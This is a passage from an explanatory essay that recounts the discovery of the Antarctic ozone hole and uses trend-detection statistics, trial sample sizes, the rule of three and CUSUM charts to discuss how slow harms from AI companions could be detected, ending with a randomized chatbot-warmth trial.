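Participants also suggested monitoring ozone at 40 to 45 kilometres, where natural variation is small and the theory predicted the largest losses, and comparing the same quiet season each year, such as summer. This was good advice for detecting the predicted harm, but anyone who followed both suggestions would have missed the largest loss, which occurred between about 12 and 24 kilometres up, over Antarctica, in the most variable season of the year.

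### The record from Halley

Staff at Halley, a British research station on the Antarctic coast, began taking ozone readings by hand in 1956, in preparation for the International Geophysical Year. The readings were meant to improve weather forecasts and test theories of how the atmosphere circulates, not to monitor the effects of CFCs. In the early 1980s the British Antarctic Survey, which ran the station, considered stopping the measurements to save money because ozone levels did not seem to be changing.

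The British Antarctic Survey quotes Gordon Dobson, who designed the instrument, as saying that the first spring ozone readings at Halley, in 1956, were about 150 units lower than he expected from Arctic measurements. He suspected a mistake or a faulty instrument until the same thing happened a year later. The cause was natural. In winter a ring of strong winds, the polar vortex, shuts Antarctica off from ozone-rich air, and in the south it lasts well into spring. The normal October value at Halley between 1956 and 1975 was about 300 units, and in October 1996 the value was 149. Without the early readings, it would have been hard to answer people who cite Dobson's low values as proof that the ozone hole is older than the CFC problem.

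Joseph Farman, who ran the British Antarctic Survey's ozone work, recalculated the record since 1957 so that the years were comparable (Farman, 1977, *Ozone measurements at British Antarctic Survey stations*). He explained in an interview that he had looked for trends from January to March because ozone varies least then (Norton, 1999, *Joseph Farman*). He found slight declines but dismissed them as noise because the records from Halley and the other British station disagreed.

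After that, a backlog built up. The observers wrote their readings on paper, and staff in Cambridge had to convert them into ozone values. Jonathan Shanklin, a physicist who joined in 1977, supervised the data entry and wrote programs to do the calculations. By chance, the backlog covered the years when ozone began to fall.

Around 1983, Shanklin prepared an open-day display to reassure visitors that spray cans and Concorde had not damaged the ozone layer. He expected the latest values to match the old ones, but they did not, according to *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole* by UKRI, Britain's public research funder. However, Norton had seen a sign from the open day reporting no change. The two accounts may be compatible, because the yearly figures had hardly moved and only the spring values looked low.

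Farman took some convincing. The instrument had been at Halley for about 15 years and might have drifted. The October average was also a poor guide, since it depends heavily on whether the vortex breaks up early or late that year. In November 1984 he and a colleague, Brian Gardiner, went through the data together and tried to find an innocent explanation:

- They took only the readings made by pointing the instrument directly at the sun, which are the most reliable. The October values were still low.
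- They looked at routine tests in which observers measured a standard lamp instead of the sun. If the instrument had been going wrong every spring, these tests should have shown it, and they showed no error nearly large enough.
- They compared seasons. Readings later in the year, after the vortex had gone, were still fairly normal, which would be odd for a broken instrument.
- They compared ozone before and after the months of winter darkness. In the early years the two values were about the same, but now the later value was lower and getting lower each year. Farman found this more persuasive than a falling line of October averages.
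- They checked temperatures and winds in the stratosphere, which had not changed in a way that could explain the loss.

*Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* (Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin, 1985), published in *Nature* in May, reported that spring ozone had fallen considerably and proposed that chlorine was responsible. October ozone at Halley had fallen from about 300 units to less than 200 in 1983. Farman and colleagues also criticised the habit of treating models of the atmosphere at 30° north as if they described the whole planet. *On the depletion of Antarctic ozone* (Solomon, Garcia and colleagues, 1986) put the spring loss at about 30%.

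The paper had stronger evidence that ozone was being lost than that chlorine was the cause. It showed that CFCs had risen while ozone fell, and suggested why the extreme cold might make Antarctica unusually sensitive to chlorine. The chemical company ICI, which saw the paper before publication, objected that the part about CFCs was poor science. Farman told Norton that he more or less agreed, but had left it in because he could see no other change in the atmosphere that might explain the loss.

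He also thought the delay had helped in one way, because a year or two earlier the drop would have been small enough to argue about, whereas by 1984 nobody needed a statistical test to see it. He was right, but the size of the drop also shows how late the discovery was. The British Antarctic Survey says someone who knew what to look for could see signs of the loss in data from 1976.

At a conference in 1984, before the British paper, Shigeru Chubachi reported unusually low ozone values from 1982 at Japan's Syowa station, but few people took notice. Farman thought Syowa's ground record was too short to convince anyone that the readings were exceptional. Halley had more than 25 years of readings from the same type of instrument.

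### What NASA's software did with the low values

NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite had been measuring ozone over the whole planet since late 1978. Its software marked very low values as suspect but did not delete them, and NASA's scientists noticed them before the British paper came out. In a popular version of the story, the software threw these values away, so NASA missed the hole until the British paper sent its scientists back to the data. Gavin (2017), in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*, a post on a blog by climate scientists, admits to having told this version many times before checking it.

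It was reasonable to flag very low values, because the software could not give a reliable answer well outside the range of existing data. The satellite measured ultraviolet light that the atmosphere scattered back into space. To turn this into an amount of ozone, the software compared it with 21 standard profiles of how ozone varies with height. These profiles had totals between 200 and 650 units, the range that scientists had data for. Gavin puts the lower limit for an unflagged value at 180 units.

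The figures below are for October between 70° and 80° south. They come from Hartmann, Watson and colleagues, in *Observations and Theories Related to Antarctic Ozone Changes*, part of a 1988 international assessment. An earlier satellite recorded the values for 1970 to 1972.

| October | Average (Dobson units) | Lowest value (Dobson units) |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 306 | 240 |
| 1971 | 334 | 249 |
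| 1972 | 337 | 237 |
| 1979 | 333 | 235 |
| 1980 | 270 | 212 |
| 1981 | 266 | 206 |
| 1982 | 283 | 186 |
| 1983 | 245 | 166 |
| 1984 | 240 | 162 |

The lowest value first went below 180 in 1983, which fits the NASA scientists' account of when the flags multiplied. Bhartia and McPeters, who worked on the data, say processing was about nine months behind, so the team did not see the October 1983 figures until June 1984, although Gavin says August. The team noticed the problem within hours and analysed it within days.

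The satellite was years past its design life of one year, so a fault was the obvious explanation, but the team soon ruled that out. Values for the rest of the world looked normal. The team then compared the satellite with an instrument on the ground. The Halley data were not in the world archive, because Farman's group saw little point in sending figures it expected to revise. The South Pole station, which the team trusted, did send its data. It had reported about 300 units for October 1983, roughly twice the satellite's value.

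The South Pole figures were wrong because the operators had read the wrong channels on their instrument, and the station's scientists withdrew the results in 1986. NASA's team had to wait for the October 1984 readings, which agreed with the satellite. The team submitted a summary to a conference that December, the same month Farman and colleagues submitted their paper, and showed its first map of the hole in August 1985.

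There had been an earlier chance to connect the two groups. In October 1983 Shanklin wrote to a NASA centre in Virginia to report values of around 200 units and ask whether satellites could confirm them. The centre did not manage the satellite instruments, and there is no record that anyone passed the question to the people who did. The question would not have helped them immediately, because they had not yet processed the data. But in June 1984 they would have known that a second instrument had recorded the same thing.

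Farman was scathing about this in an oral history that a reader quotes beneath Gavin's post. He said that NASA's system had flagged about 70% of one October's data and that nobody was told. This conflicts with the account of the NASA scientists, who were in a better position to know. He did credit NASA with not deleting the values. Because NASA had kept the original measurements, the team could add rough profiles for very low ozone and process them again. The errors turned out to be small. The maps confirmed the Halley readings and showed that the loss covered the whole continent, which readings from a single station could not show.

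The table also suggests that the flag was not the main reason NASA was late. Average ozone fell from 333 units in 1979 to 270 in 1980, when even the lowest value was well above the limit. Anyone who plotted the October averages could have seen the drop by 1982, though they might reasonably have attributed it to natural variation. Few people had a reason to try, because contamination had damaged the instruments in their first year and an international panel had judged them unsuitable for detecting the small changes that models predicted.

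UKRI cites an estimate by the consultancy Deloitte that international action on CFCs would have come five to ten years later without the Halley discovery. That delay seems much too long. NASA had submitted its own results by December 1984, and Gavin is probably right that one of the other groups would have reported the hole soon afterwards.

### Testing three explanations

By late 1985 scientists accepted that the hole was real but disagreed about the cause. Hartmann and colleagues describe three theories. One was that chlorine from CFCs, helped by bromine from similar chemicals, was destroying the ozone. Another was that atmospheric circulation had changed, so that air with little ozone was rising into the stratosphere from below. The third was that solar activity was making extra nitrogen oxides, which also destroy ozone. All three could explain why ozone was falling, so more measurements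 of ozone alone would not have shown which was right.

But the theories differed on what else should be in the air. In August and September 1987, NASA flew two aircraft into the vortex from Punta Arenas, Chile. One, the ER-2, could reach about 18.5 kilometres, well inside the layer where ozone was disappearing.

| Theory | What the air should contain | What the instruments found |
|---|---|---|
| Rising air | More of the long-lived gases that come from below | These gases stayed roughly constant in September while ozone fell |
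| Solar activity | More nitrogen oxides | 0.5 to 4 parts per billion of reactive nitrogen in the affected air, against 8 to 12 outside it |
| Chlorine | Much more chlorine monoxide | 100 to 500 times as much as at the same height in middle latitudes |

The timing also pointed to chlorine as the cause. *Ozone destruction by chlorine radicals within the Antarctic vortex* (Anderson, Brune and Proffitt, 1989) analysed data from the ER-2 flights between 23 August and 22 September. At the start, chlorine monoxide was already very high, but ozone at the aircraft's altitude had fallen by only about 15%. In August, places with more chlorine monoxide tended to have more ozone too. By mid-September, ozone was low where chlorine monoxide was high, even over short distances. We would expect this change if the chlorine was there first and then destroyed the ozone as sunlight returned.

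A correlation like this could still have a common cause, such as the cold, so it mattered that the rate of ozone loss also matched. *Free radicals within the Antarctic vortex* (1991) compares how fast ozone disappeared with how fast the measured chlorine and bromine should have destroyed it, using better laboratory figures than scientists had in 1987. Together with the high chlorine monoxide and its relation to ozone, this comparison tied the hole to CFCs.

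The measurements also helped explain why the models had failed. Most of the chlorine from CFCs normally ends up in two compounds that do not destroy ozone. In the Antarctic winter, the stratosphere cools below −78°C and thin clouds form. Reactions on the cloud particles turn these compounds into forms that sunlight can break up, releasing active chlorine that destroys ozone. The clouds also take up nitrogen compounds that would otherwise make the chlorine harmless again. The models of the early 1980s did not include these reactions.

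The harm was also out of proportion to the dose. Chlorine in the stratosphere had probably doubled in about 15 years, but spring ozone over Antarctica had halved, with most of the loss after 1979. Hartmann and colleagues discuss the idea that the loss speeds up sharply once chlorine compounds exceed a critical amount relative to nitrogen compounds. If that is right, even perfect measurements from the 1960s and early 1970s would have given little warning of the later loss.

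Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to limit CFCs, in September 1987, before the science was complete and while the aircraft were still flying. UKRI says that the Halley research led directly to the treaty. Bhartia and McPeters think that the hole arguably had no direct influence on the signing, since plans to phase out CFCs had begun before the discovery, but that it helped greatly to win acceptance for the treaty afterwards. Later amendments tightened the limits, and countries had phased out CFC production by 2010.

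### Recognising recovery by its pattern

To find out whether the treaty is working, scientists have to detect a slow rise in ozone and show that falling chlorine levels caused it. Ozone could also rise because the weather has been favourable for a few years, or because greenhouse gases cool the upper stratosphere, which slows the reactions that destroy ozone there.

Wang, Solomon and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting the Recovery of Antarctic Ozone*, separated these causes with a method from climate research. Each cause should change ozone by different amounts at different heights and in different months, and this pattern is its "fingerprint". Less chlorine, for instance, should raise ozone in the lower stratosphere mainly in spring.

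To calculate it, the team ran a climate model ten times with the same greenhouse gases and ozone-depleting chemicals. Natural variation took a different course in each run. The average of the ten runs showed the effect of the gases, because most of the natural variation cancelled out. The differences between the runs showed what chance alone could do. The team then compared the fingerprint with satellite measurements:

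signal-to-noise ratio = C(O, F) / SD[C(N, F)]

Here *O* is the observed pattern of trends, *F* is the fingerprint and *N* is a pattern that arose by chance in the model. *C* is the covariance, which measures how much two patterns rise and fall together, and *SD* is the standard deviation over many chance patterns. A high ratio means the real atmosphere resembles the fingerprint much more closely than chance patterns usually do.

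For 2005 to 2018, the match was significant at the 5% level. The part of the fingerprint due to falling levels of CFCs and similar chemicals explained the observations considerably better than the part due to greenhouse gases. This is good evidence that the controls are working, and it is stronger than an upward trend alone because another cause would have to produce the same changes at the same heights and in the same months.

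But the 95% figure is probably a little high. Several events after 2018, including the Australian wildfires of 2020 and a huge volcanic eruption in 2022, helped produce unusually large ozone holes. The model runs left these events out, so Wang and colleagues ended the main analysis in 2018. With data to the end of 2023, the result was significant only at the 10% level. The team also relied mainly on one model.

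In September, recovery emerged from natural variation around 2018. Based on the model, October and November should have followed in about 2021, but Wang and colleagues could not yet detect a recovery due to falling chlorine in those months, probably because of the bad years after 2020. Depletion has also made recovery harder to detect. At today's chlorine levels, natural variation in spring ozone in the lower stratosphere is more than twice what it was before the hole, because a cold year now also brings extra chemical destruction. UKRI does not expect a full recovery until after 2070, and Wang and colleagues warn of a coming gap in the satellite measurements that this method needs.

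### The unexpected CFC-11 emissions

Scientists can check compliance with the treaty much sooner by measuring the CFCs themselves. CFC-11, once widely used to make foam, lasts for about 50 years in the atmosphere. If all emissions stopped, the amount in the air would fall by about 2% a year. A slower decline means some is still escaping, as it does from old foam and equipment. Those leaks should shrink over time, so the decline should not slow down.

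In 2018, scientists led by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that the atmospheric concentration of CFC-11, an ozone-depleting chemical, had been falling only about half as fast since about 2012 as it had before. The most likely explanation was new production, although countries were reporting almost none. The researchers could not tell from global figures who was responsible. In 2019, another team used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan, along with wind direction, to trace much of the increase in emissions to two provinces in eastern China, where foam makers were the likely source. The Chinese government took action, and Jonathan Shanklin, one of the scientists who discovered the ozone hole, told UKRI that the decline was back on track.

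The air measurements revealed a breach about six years after it began, which the official production reports had not shown. Ozone measurements would almost certainly have taken much longer to reveal it, because even the effect of the worldwide CFC phase-out was only just detectable over Antarctica by 2018.

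## How long a record must be before a slow trend shows

The scientists who met in Boulder in 1977 could not agree on how small a change in ozone they could detect. Whether a trend can be detected depends on how fast it is, how much the measurements vary for other reasons, how closely each measurement resembles the last, and how long the record is. In *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998) used the first three to calculate how many years of monthly data are needed. They developed their formula for atmospheric data, but it also works for other monthly series, such as the average loneliness score in a survey of people who use an AI companion.

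### The detection-time formula

The formula starts from a straight line plus noise:

Yₜ = μ + ω × (t/12) + Nₜ

Here *Yₜ* is the measurement in month *t*, *μ* is the starting level, *ω* is the trend per year and *Nₜ* is the noise, meaning everything that pushes a month above or below the line. The noise has some memory:

Nₜ = φNₜ₋₁ + εₜ

The autocorrelation *φ* is the share of one month's deviation that carries over to the next, on average, and *εₜ* is a new random disturbance. If *φ* is 0.5 and loneliness is 4 points above the line in May, the best guess for June is 2 points above it.

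Anyone who fits a line to *n* years of such data will get the trend slightly wrong. The standard deviation of the estimated trend is roughly

σ_N × √((1 + φ)/(1 − φ)) ÷ n^(3/2)

where *σ_N* is the standard deviation of the noise. The error shrinks quickly as the record grows, for two reasons. A longer record has more measurements, which divides the error by √*n*. The measurements also span more time, which divides it by *n* again, because a few odd months tilt a long line less than a short one. Autocorrelation makes the error larger, since a run of high months near the end of the record looks like a rising trend.

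Weatherhead and colleagues count a trend as real if the estimate is more than two standard deviations from zero, which is roughly the usual 5% significance level. A true trend of exactly two standard deviations would pass this test only half the time, because the estimate is as likely to fall below the true value as above it. For a 90% chance of passing, the trend has to be about 3.3 standard deviations. Setting the trend equal to 3.3 times the error and solving for *n* gives the formula:

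years needed ≈ [3.3 × (σ_N ÷ yearly trend) × √((1 + φ)/(1 − φ))]^(2/3)

Suppose that average loneliness rises by 1 point a year, the monthly noise is 2 points and the autocorrelation *φ* is 0.5. Then the bracket is 3.3 × 2 × 1.73, or about 11.4, and the record must be 5.1 years long. (A more exact calculation in the paper gives 4.9.) Halving the noise or doubling the trend cuts this to 3.2 years, because only their ratio matters. With the original noise and trend but no autocorrelation, it would take 3.5 years. If the trend were 0.1 points a year and *φ* were still 0.5, it would take about 24 years.

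Weatherhead and colleagues found that detecting a trend of 5% a decade in typical environmental data takes from about 10 to more than 20 years of records. If the noise is 10% of the average level, detection takes 16 years without autocorrelation and 23 years with an autocorrelation (*φ*) of 0.5. With the same noise and an autocorrelation of 0.5, a trend of 1% a decade would take 69 years to detect.

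What is measured, and where, can matter as much as how long the record runs, because a small change in a steady measure can show up before a larger change in a noisy one. Weatherhead and colleagues estimated that a 5% trend in ground-level ozone would take 12 years to detect at Cape Grim in Tasmania and 56 years in Samoa, where the readings are much noisier.

The formula also helps explain the trouble in Boulder. Total ozone at Tateno, Japan, had noise of 3.1% and a *φ* of 0.32, so the predicted loss of 0.07% a year would have taken about 35 years to detect from that station alone.

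These figures are less certain than they look, because *σ_N* and *φ* in the formula must themselves be estimated. A few years of data are enough to estimate *σ_N* fairly well, but estimating *φ* takes longer. For a trend of 0.3% a year at Tateno, the estimated record length is about 14 years, but someone with only two years of data for estimating *φ* could say only that it was probably between 9 and 20 years.

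Noise can also persist longer than the formula assumes. Vyushin, Fioletov and Shepherd (2007), in *Impact of long-range correlations on trend detection in total ozone*, found that unusual ozone values in the middle and high northern latitudes faded more slowly than the simple model implies. Accounting for this raised the uncertainty about the trend by a factor of about 1.5 and delayed the expected detection of recovery from about 2030 to about 2045. But when they fitted two straight lines to the same data, instead of a curve based on chlorine levels, recovery was already almost detectable. They called this interpretation "rather controversial". The expected date therefore moved by decades depending on the shape the analyst assumed for the trend, and nobody knows that shape for most harms from AI.

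### How many people a short trial needs

A trial that randomly assigns people to two groups doesn't need years of monthly data. Both groups go through the same exam season and winter, so comparing them removes most of the noise they share. The remaining noise comes from differences between people, and researchers can reduce it by recruiting more of them.

For an effect of *d* standard deviations, the number of people needed in each group is about

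2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, which researchers conventionally call small, takes about 390 people per group.

That is the number for an effect that has fully arrived. If it builds up evenly over a year, a trial that stops early sees only part of it:

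| Length of trial | Effect by the end (standard deviations) | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 0.015 | 66,000 |
| 12 weeks | 0.046 | 7,400 |
| 26 weeks | 0.1 | 1,570 |
| 52 weeks | 0.2 | 390 |

Halving the length of the trial quadruples the number of people needed. The four-week trial therefore uses 13 times as many person-weeks as the year-long one to detect the same harm. Measuring everyone at the start as well as the end would roughly halve the number of people needed in either trial, if the two scores have a correlation of 0.7.

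The even build-up is a guess, and the answer is very sensitive to it. If the effect grew with the square of time, slowly at first and then faster, it would be about 0.001 standard deviations after four weeks, and the trial would need some 11 million people per group. If most of the effect came in the first month, a few hundred might be enough. And if nothing happened until the third month, no number would be enough. (A later section covers what the actual trials of chatbots, which lasted weeks, have found.)

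A company with hundreds of millions of users could put 66,000 people in each group. But an effect of 0.015 standard deviations is so small that a minor flaw in the trial could hide it. Suppose 1% of the chatbot group drop out, and they are 1.5 standard deviations lonelier than average. Their absence lowers the group's average loneliness by 0.015 standard deviations, which cancels the whole effect.

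### The rule of three and harms that start late

Some harms either happen to a person or don't, such as a hospital admission. When a trial of *n* people records none, the true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. This is the rule of three, which gave the upper limit for OpenAI's replayed tasks earlier. It follows from the chance of seeing no cases, which is (1 − *p*)ⁿ at a true rate of *p*. The highest rate that would still produce no cases 5% of the time solves

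(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule for samples of more than 30 to surgeons reporting new operations with no deaths or complications.

Drug regulators use the same reasoning. The European Medicines Agency's *Population Exposure* (1995), a guideline for drugs taken for months or years, accepts 100 patients followed for at least a year as part of the safety evidence. If none of them has a serious adverse event, the one-year rate is probably no more than 3%. That is a weak guarantee, and according to the guideline, trials before approval are unlikely to reveal much about events that affect fewer than one patient in 1,000.

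The bound is even weaker if the trial could have missed cases or if few of its participants are at risk. A method that catches only half of all cases doubles the bound to 6/*n*. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule also applies to subgroups. If 1,500 people try a chatbot and none is harmed, the upper bound on the rate is about 0.2%, but if only 50 of them are teenagers, the bound for teenagers is 6%. Counting conversations instead of people can make the bound look much tighter than it is, because a thousand conversations with 50 people are not a thousand independent trials if the risk depends on the person.

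*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see a claim of "no serious adverse effects" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. The rule of three accounts for the number of patients but not the length of the study. Suppose an AI companion causes no harm for five months, then causes a breakdown in 10% of its users during the sixth. A four-week trial with 1,000 people finds no breakdowns, and the rule puts the rate below 0.3%. A hundred such trials find none among 100,000 people, and the limit falls to 0.003%. That limit is correct for the first four weeks of use, but the rate over six months is still 10%. More four-week trials would not reveal the harm, because a harmless companion would also produce no breakdowns in that time.

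Adding up everyone's time in a trial can hide how short the trial was. Following 13,000 people for four weeks gives 1,000 person-years, the same as following 1,000 people for a year. But as CTSpedia's *Incidence Rate Using Person-Time* explains, treating these as equivalent assumes that the incidence rate is constant, in which case following two people for 50 years is as informative as following 100 people for one year.

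The drug guideline states that most adverse events first occur within a few months, and it usually calls for 300 to 600 patients to be treated for six months. It calls for the further 100 to be treated for a year because some serious events may appear only after six months. If animal studies or similar drugs suggest a late harm, the developer needs more patients or a longer study. This is sensible, but the year is a compromise, and the trials would miss a harm that took two years to appear unless something had already raised suspicion.

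### Watching continuously with a cumulative sum

After an AI system is released, a company or regulator can check each new measurement for signs of harm as it arrives, rather than choosing one date for a test. The simplest method is to raise an alarm when a measurement is more than three standard deviations from its normal level. This works for sudden large changes but is poor at finding small lasting ones.

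A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, is better at this because it adds up small deviations. The first step is to convert each measurement into *y*, the number of standard deviations above its normal level. The running total is then

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + yᵢ − k)

The allowance *k* is usually half the shift the user wants to detect. Subtracting it each time keeps ordinary variation from building up, and the total never goes below zero, so a long run of good values can't offset later bad ones. When the total exceeds a threshold *h*, the chart signals an alarm. A second total detects falls in the same way.

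A textbook chapter, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, has an example with a normal level of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. The true average rises to about 56.5 at the eighth value. With *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5, the upper total goes as follows:

| Observation | Value | y | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.2 | −1.96 | 0 |
| 2 | 56.2 | 1.24 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 51.2 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 60.7 | 2.14 | 2.13 |
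| 5 | 45.2 | −0.95 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 49.8 | −0.03 | 0.14 |
| 7 | 52.5 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 59.8 | 1.95 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 59.5 | 1.89 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 59.3 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 55.7 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 57.2 | 1.43 | 5.91 (alarm) |

The alarm comes at the fifth value after the change. The simple three-standard-deviation rule would not have raised an alarm, because it requires a value above 65. The highest value in the series, 60.7, came before the change.

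The threshold sets the balance between false alarms and delay. When nothing has changed, this chart gives a false alarm about once in 465 observations. It takes about 10 observations to detect a shift of one standard deviation and 38 to detect half of one, while the simple rule takes 44 and 155. Lowering *h* to 4 cuts the CUSUM's delays to about 8 and 27 observations, but false alarms then come every 168 observations, according to R Documentation's *xcusum.arl*. With weekly data, that means a false alarm about every three years instead of every nine. A company tracking 100 separate measures would get one roughly every five weeks at the higher threshold and every twelve days at the lower one. Staff who keep investigating false alarms may stop taking alarms seriously.

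Most of these figures are for a sudden shift, but a cumulative harm is more likely to creep up. Knoth's *xDcusum.arl* lists results for a CUSUM under slow drift. When the average moved by a thousandth of a standard deviation per observation, the alarm took 187 observations on average, or more than three and a half years of weekly data. With a drift a tenth as fast, it took 475. By then the average had moved by only a twentieth of a standard deviation, so many of those alarms were probably due to chance. The chart is slow because it subtracts the allowance *k* at every observation, and at first the drift adds less than that to the total. A smaller *k* helps, but it requires a higher threshold *h* to keep false alarms rare. Autocorrelation is a problem here too, because a run of high values can push the total over the threshold when nothing has changed.

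An alarm also doesn't identify the cause. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* describes a chart applied to past birth records, which signalled a rise in babies with low Apgar scores (a quick rating of a newborn's condition) to 27 in the year, ten more than expected. Staff using the chart at the time could have investigated during the rise, but they would have had to check the data for errors before looking for a reason.

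### What millions of users can and cannot fix

AI companies have far more data than Halley or Tateno produced, which nearly eliminates one source of error, the luck of who answered. Suppose individual loneliness scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. The average of 100 people will then be off by about 2 points through that luck, and the average of 10,000 people by about 0.2. Large samples also make it possible to study rare events and small groups, such as teenagers who use an AI companion late at night.

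Some noise comes from events that affect everyone at once, such as holidays or bad news, and adding people doesn't average it out. If this shared noise is 1 point a month, the total noise falls from 2.2 points with 100 people to 1.02 with 10,000 and 1.00 with a million. Beyond that, only a longer record or a comparison group will make a slow trend easier to detect.

A large sample doesn't shorten latency either, or remove confounding, where another factor affects both the exposure and the outcome. A survey of ten million people could measure precisely how much lonelier users of AI companions are than other people without showing whether the companions caused the difference.

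The baseline can also shift because the users change. Suppose existing users have an average loneliness score of 40, and newcomers with an average of 50 grow to a fifth of all users. The overall average rises to 42 although nobody has become lonelier. Hospitals have a similar problem when the mix of patients changes. Wittenberg (2022), in *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*, tested more than 100,000 scenarios based on heart surgery and found that patients' average risk affected how often the charts gave false alarms, even though the charts adjusted for each patient's risk.

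*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring released models as detecting change from a baseline, and notes that a fixed baseline may not be adequate when agents learn or drift. Updating the baseline continually can address this, but it can also hide slow harms. If a company compares each month with the previous three, a rise of 1 point a year appears as only a fraction of a point in each comparison and may never trigger an alarm, however long it continues.

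Frequent model updates may be the worst problem, because they can make the readings jump, as replacing an instrument can in atmospheric science. Analysts who ignore a jump in the middle of a record can mistake it for a trend. A jump of 2 points halfway through five years of data produces a false trend of about 0.6 points a year. Weatherhead and colleagues found that ultraviolet light in Albuquerque seemed to be falling by 0.85% a year, but the trend disappeared when they allowed for one abrupt drop in 1986.

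Allowing for a jump of unknown size makes a trend take longer to detect, because the analyst can no longer compare the level before the jump with the level after it. One jump halfway through the record makes the time needed about 50 to 60% longer, so the five years in the loneliness example become about eight. Regular updates lengthen it much more. Without autocorrelation, detection in the same example takes 3.5 years. If an update shifts the scores by an unknown amount once a year, only the slope within each year is informative, and by the same mathematics detection takes about 44 years. With an update every three months, the gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, it takes nearly 800 years.

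Atmospheric scientists reduce this added error by running the old and new instruments side by side for a while to measure the jump. In one of the paper's examples, a break in the middle of a ten-year record makes the error in the trend 1.8 times as large, but a good comparison of the two instruments brings this down to 1.2. An AI company could do the same by keeping some randomly chosen users on the old model for a few months after each update (a later section covers such comparison groups). But a new model can change its users, whereas a new instrument doesn't change the ozone it measures. If each update makes people a little lonelier, subtracting every jump removes that harm from the record.

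## What weeks of chatbot use do to people

Several research groups have randomly assigned volunteers to different chatbots and followed them for three or four weeks. The volunteers' feelings about the chatbot changed, and in one trial so did their satisfaction with other people, but the trials found almost no effect on loneliness or mental health. Other researchers have spent about a year following people who already use AI companions. That is long enough for slower effects to appear, but these users chose how much to chat, so it is much harder to tell what the chatbot caused.

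### A month with a chatbot that seeks a relationship

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues reported the largest of these trials in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). They recruited 2,028 adults, representative of the UK population, to talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had one conversation at the start of the month and answered questions at the end. Nearly nine in ten people in each group finished.

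The team varied how hard Llama 3.1 70B tried to befriend its user. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal calculations to push its replies in a chosen direction. Adding the full vector made the model warm, humorous and more likely to claim feelings and experiences. Subtracting it made the model cold and formal. The team used five settings from −1 to +1, with 0 as the unaltered model. They could have given the model written instructions instead, but users can persuade a model to ignore its instructions, and a steering vector is harder to override.

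People were also randomly assigned to talk about either personal and emotional matters or British politics. Some of the models could use information from earlier conversations, but this made little difference.

The table compares the warm models (settings above 0) with the cold ones (below 0) on scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Average lead of the warm models | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
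| How engaging the model was | 7.4 | Fell from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it was | 0.2 (not significant) | None detected |
| Feeling understood by it | 10.3 | Narrowed |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 | Widened |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | 5.8 | Measured only before and after |

Kirk and colleagues emphasise that people got used to the warm models, whose engagingness ratings fell by 0.17 points a session. But the cold models' ratings rose by 0.19 points a session, so slightly more than half of the narrowing in the gap between them came from people growing more interested in models that had seemed dull at first.

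Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking something (the pleasure it gives) from wanting it (the drive to have it again). The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave cigarettes that no longer give much pleasure. Kirk and colleagues used ratings of how engaging and likeable the model was to measure liking, and sadness at the end of conversations to measure wanting. On these measures the two diverged, with sadness rising by about 1.9 points a week on average, and faster with the warm models, while their appeal declined.

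This is weaker evidence of a gradual build-up than it seems, because most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose access to the model, and the extra rise with warm models was only just statistically significant. The wish for future companionship is better evidence that repetition matters. A month of conversations with a warm model increased this wish, but a single conversation had no detectable effect on it a month later.

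The team let people say goodbye to the model at the end, which took extra time, so as not to rely only on questionnaires. After a month, 44% did so, and the odds were twice as high as after a single conversation. But the team did not randomly assign people to the month-long or single-conversation study, and goodbye rates did not differ significantly between the warm and cold models overall. Many users of the coldest model also said goodbye, and 16% of them felt worse as a result.

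The team also looked at whether each person's liking and wanting rose or fell. In 23% of people, wanting rose while liking fell, which the team treats as a signal of dependency. That share is not alarming in itself, because wanting rose in 68% of people and liking fell in 41%, so 28% would have shown both by chance if the two were unrelated. Comparing the randomly assigned groups is more informative. For every 23 people given a warm model instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern. With both a warm model and emotional conversations, it was about one more for every 11 people. The pattern is based only on trends in people's ratings, so it can't be used to diagnose dependency.

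Engagingness, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a warmth setting of about +0.5 and were lower at +1, perhaps because the warmest model's displays of emotion put people off. A tester who tried only the two extremes would therefore have underestimated the effects of a moderately warm model. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and estimated that the median 2025 model behaved like a setting of about +0.3, near the peak. Everyone had roughly the same amount of conversation, so these results don't show whether two hours of use a day has a greater effect than ten minutes.

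None of this had a detectable effect on participants' emotional or social health in the trial. Before and after the month, they filled in standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, wellbeing and social ties, which the team combined into one score for emotional health and another for social health. The difference between warm and cold models was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to +0.05) and 0.04 for social health, which was not significant. People felt a little better straight after talking to a warm model, but this effect shrank over the month.

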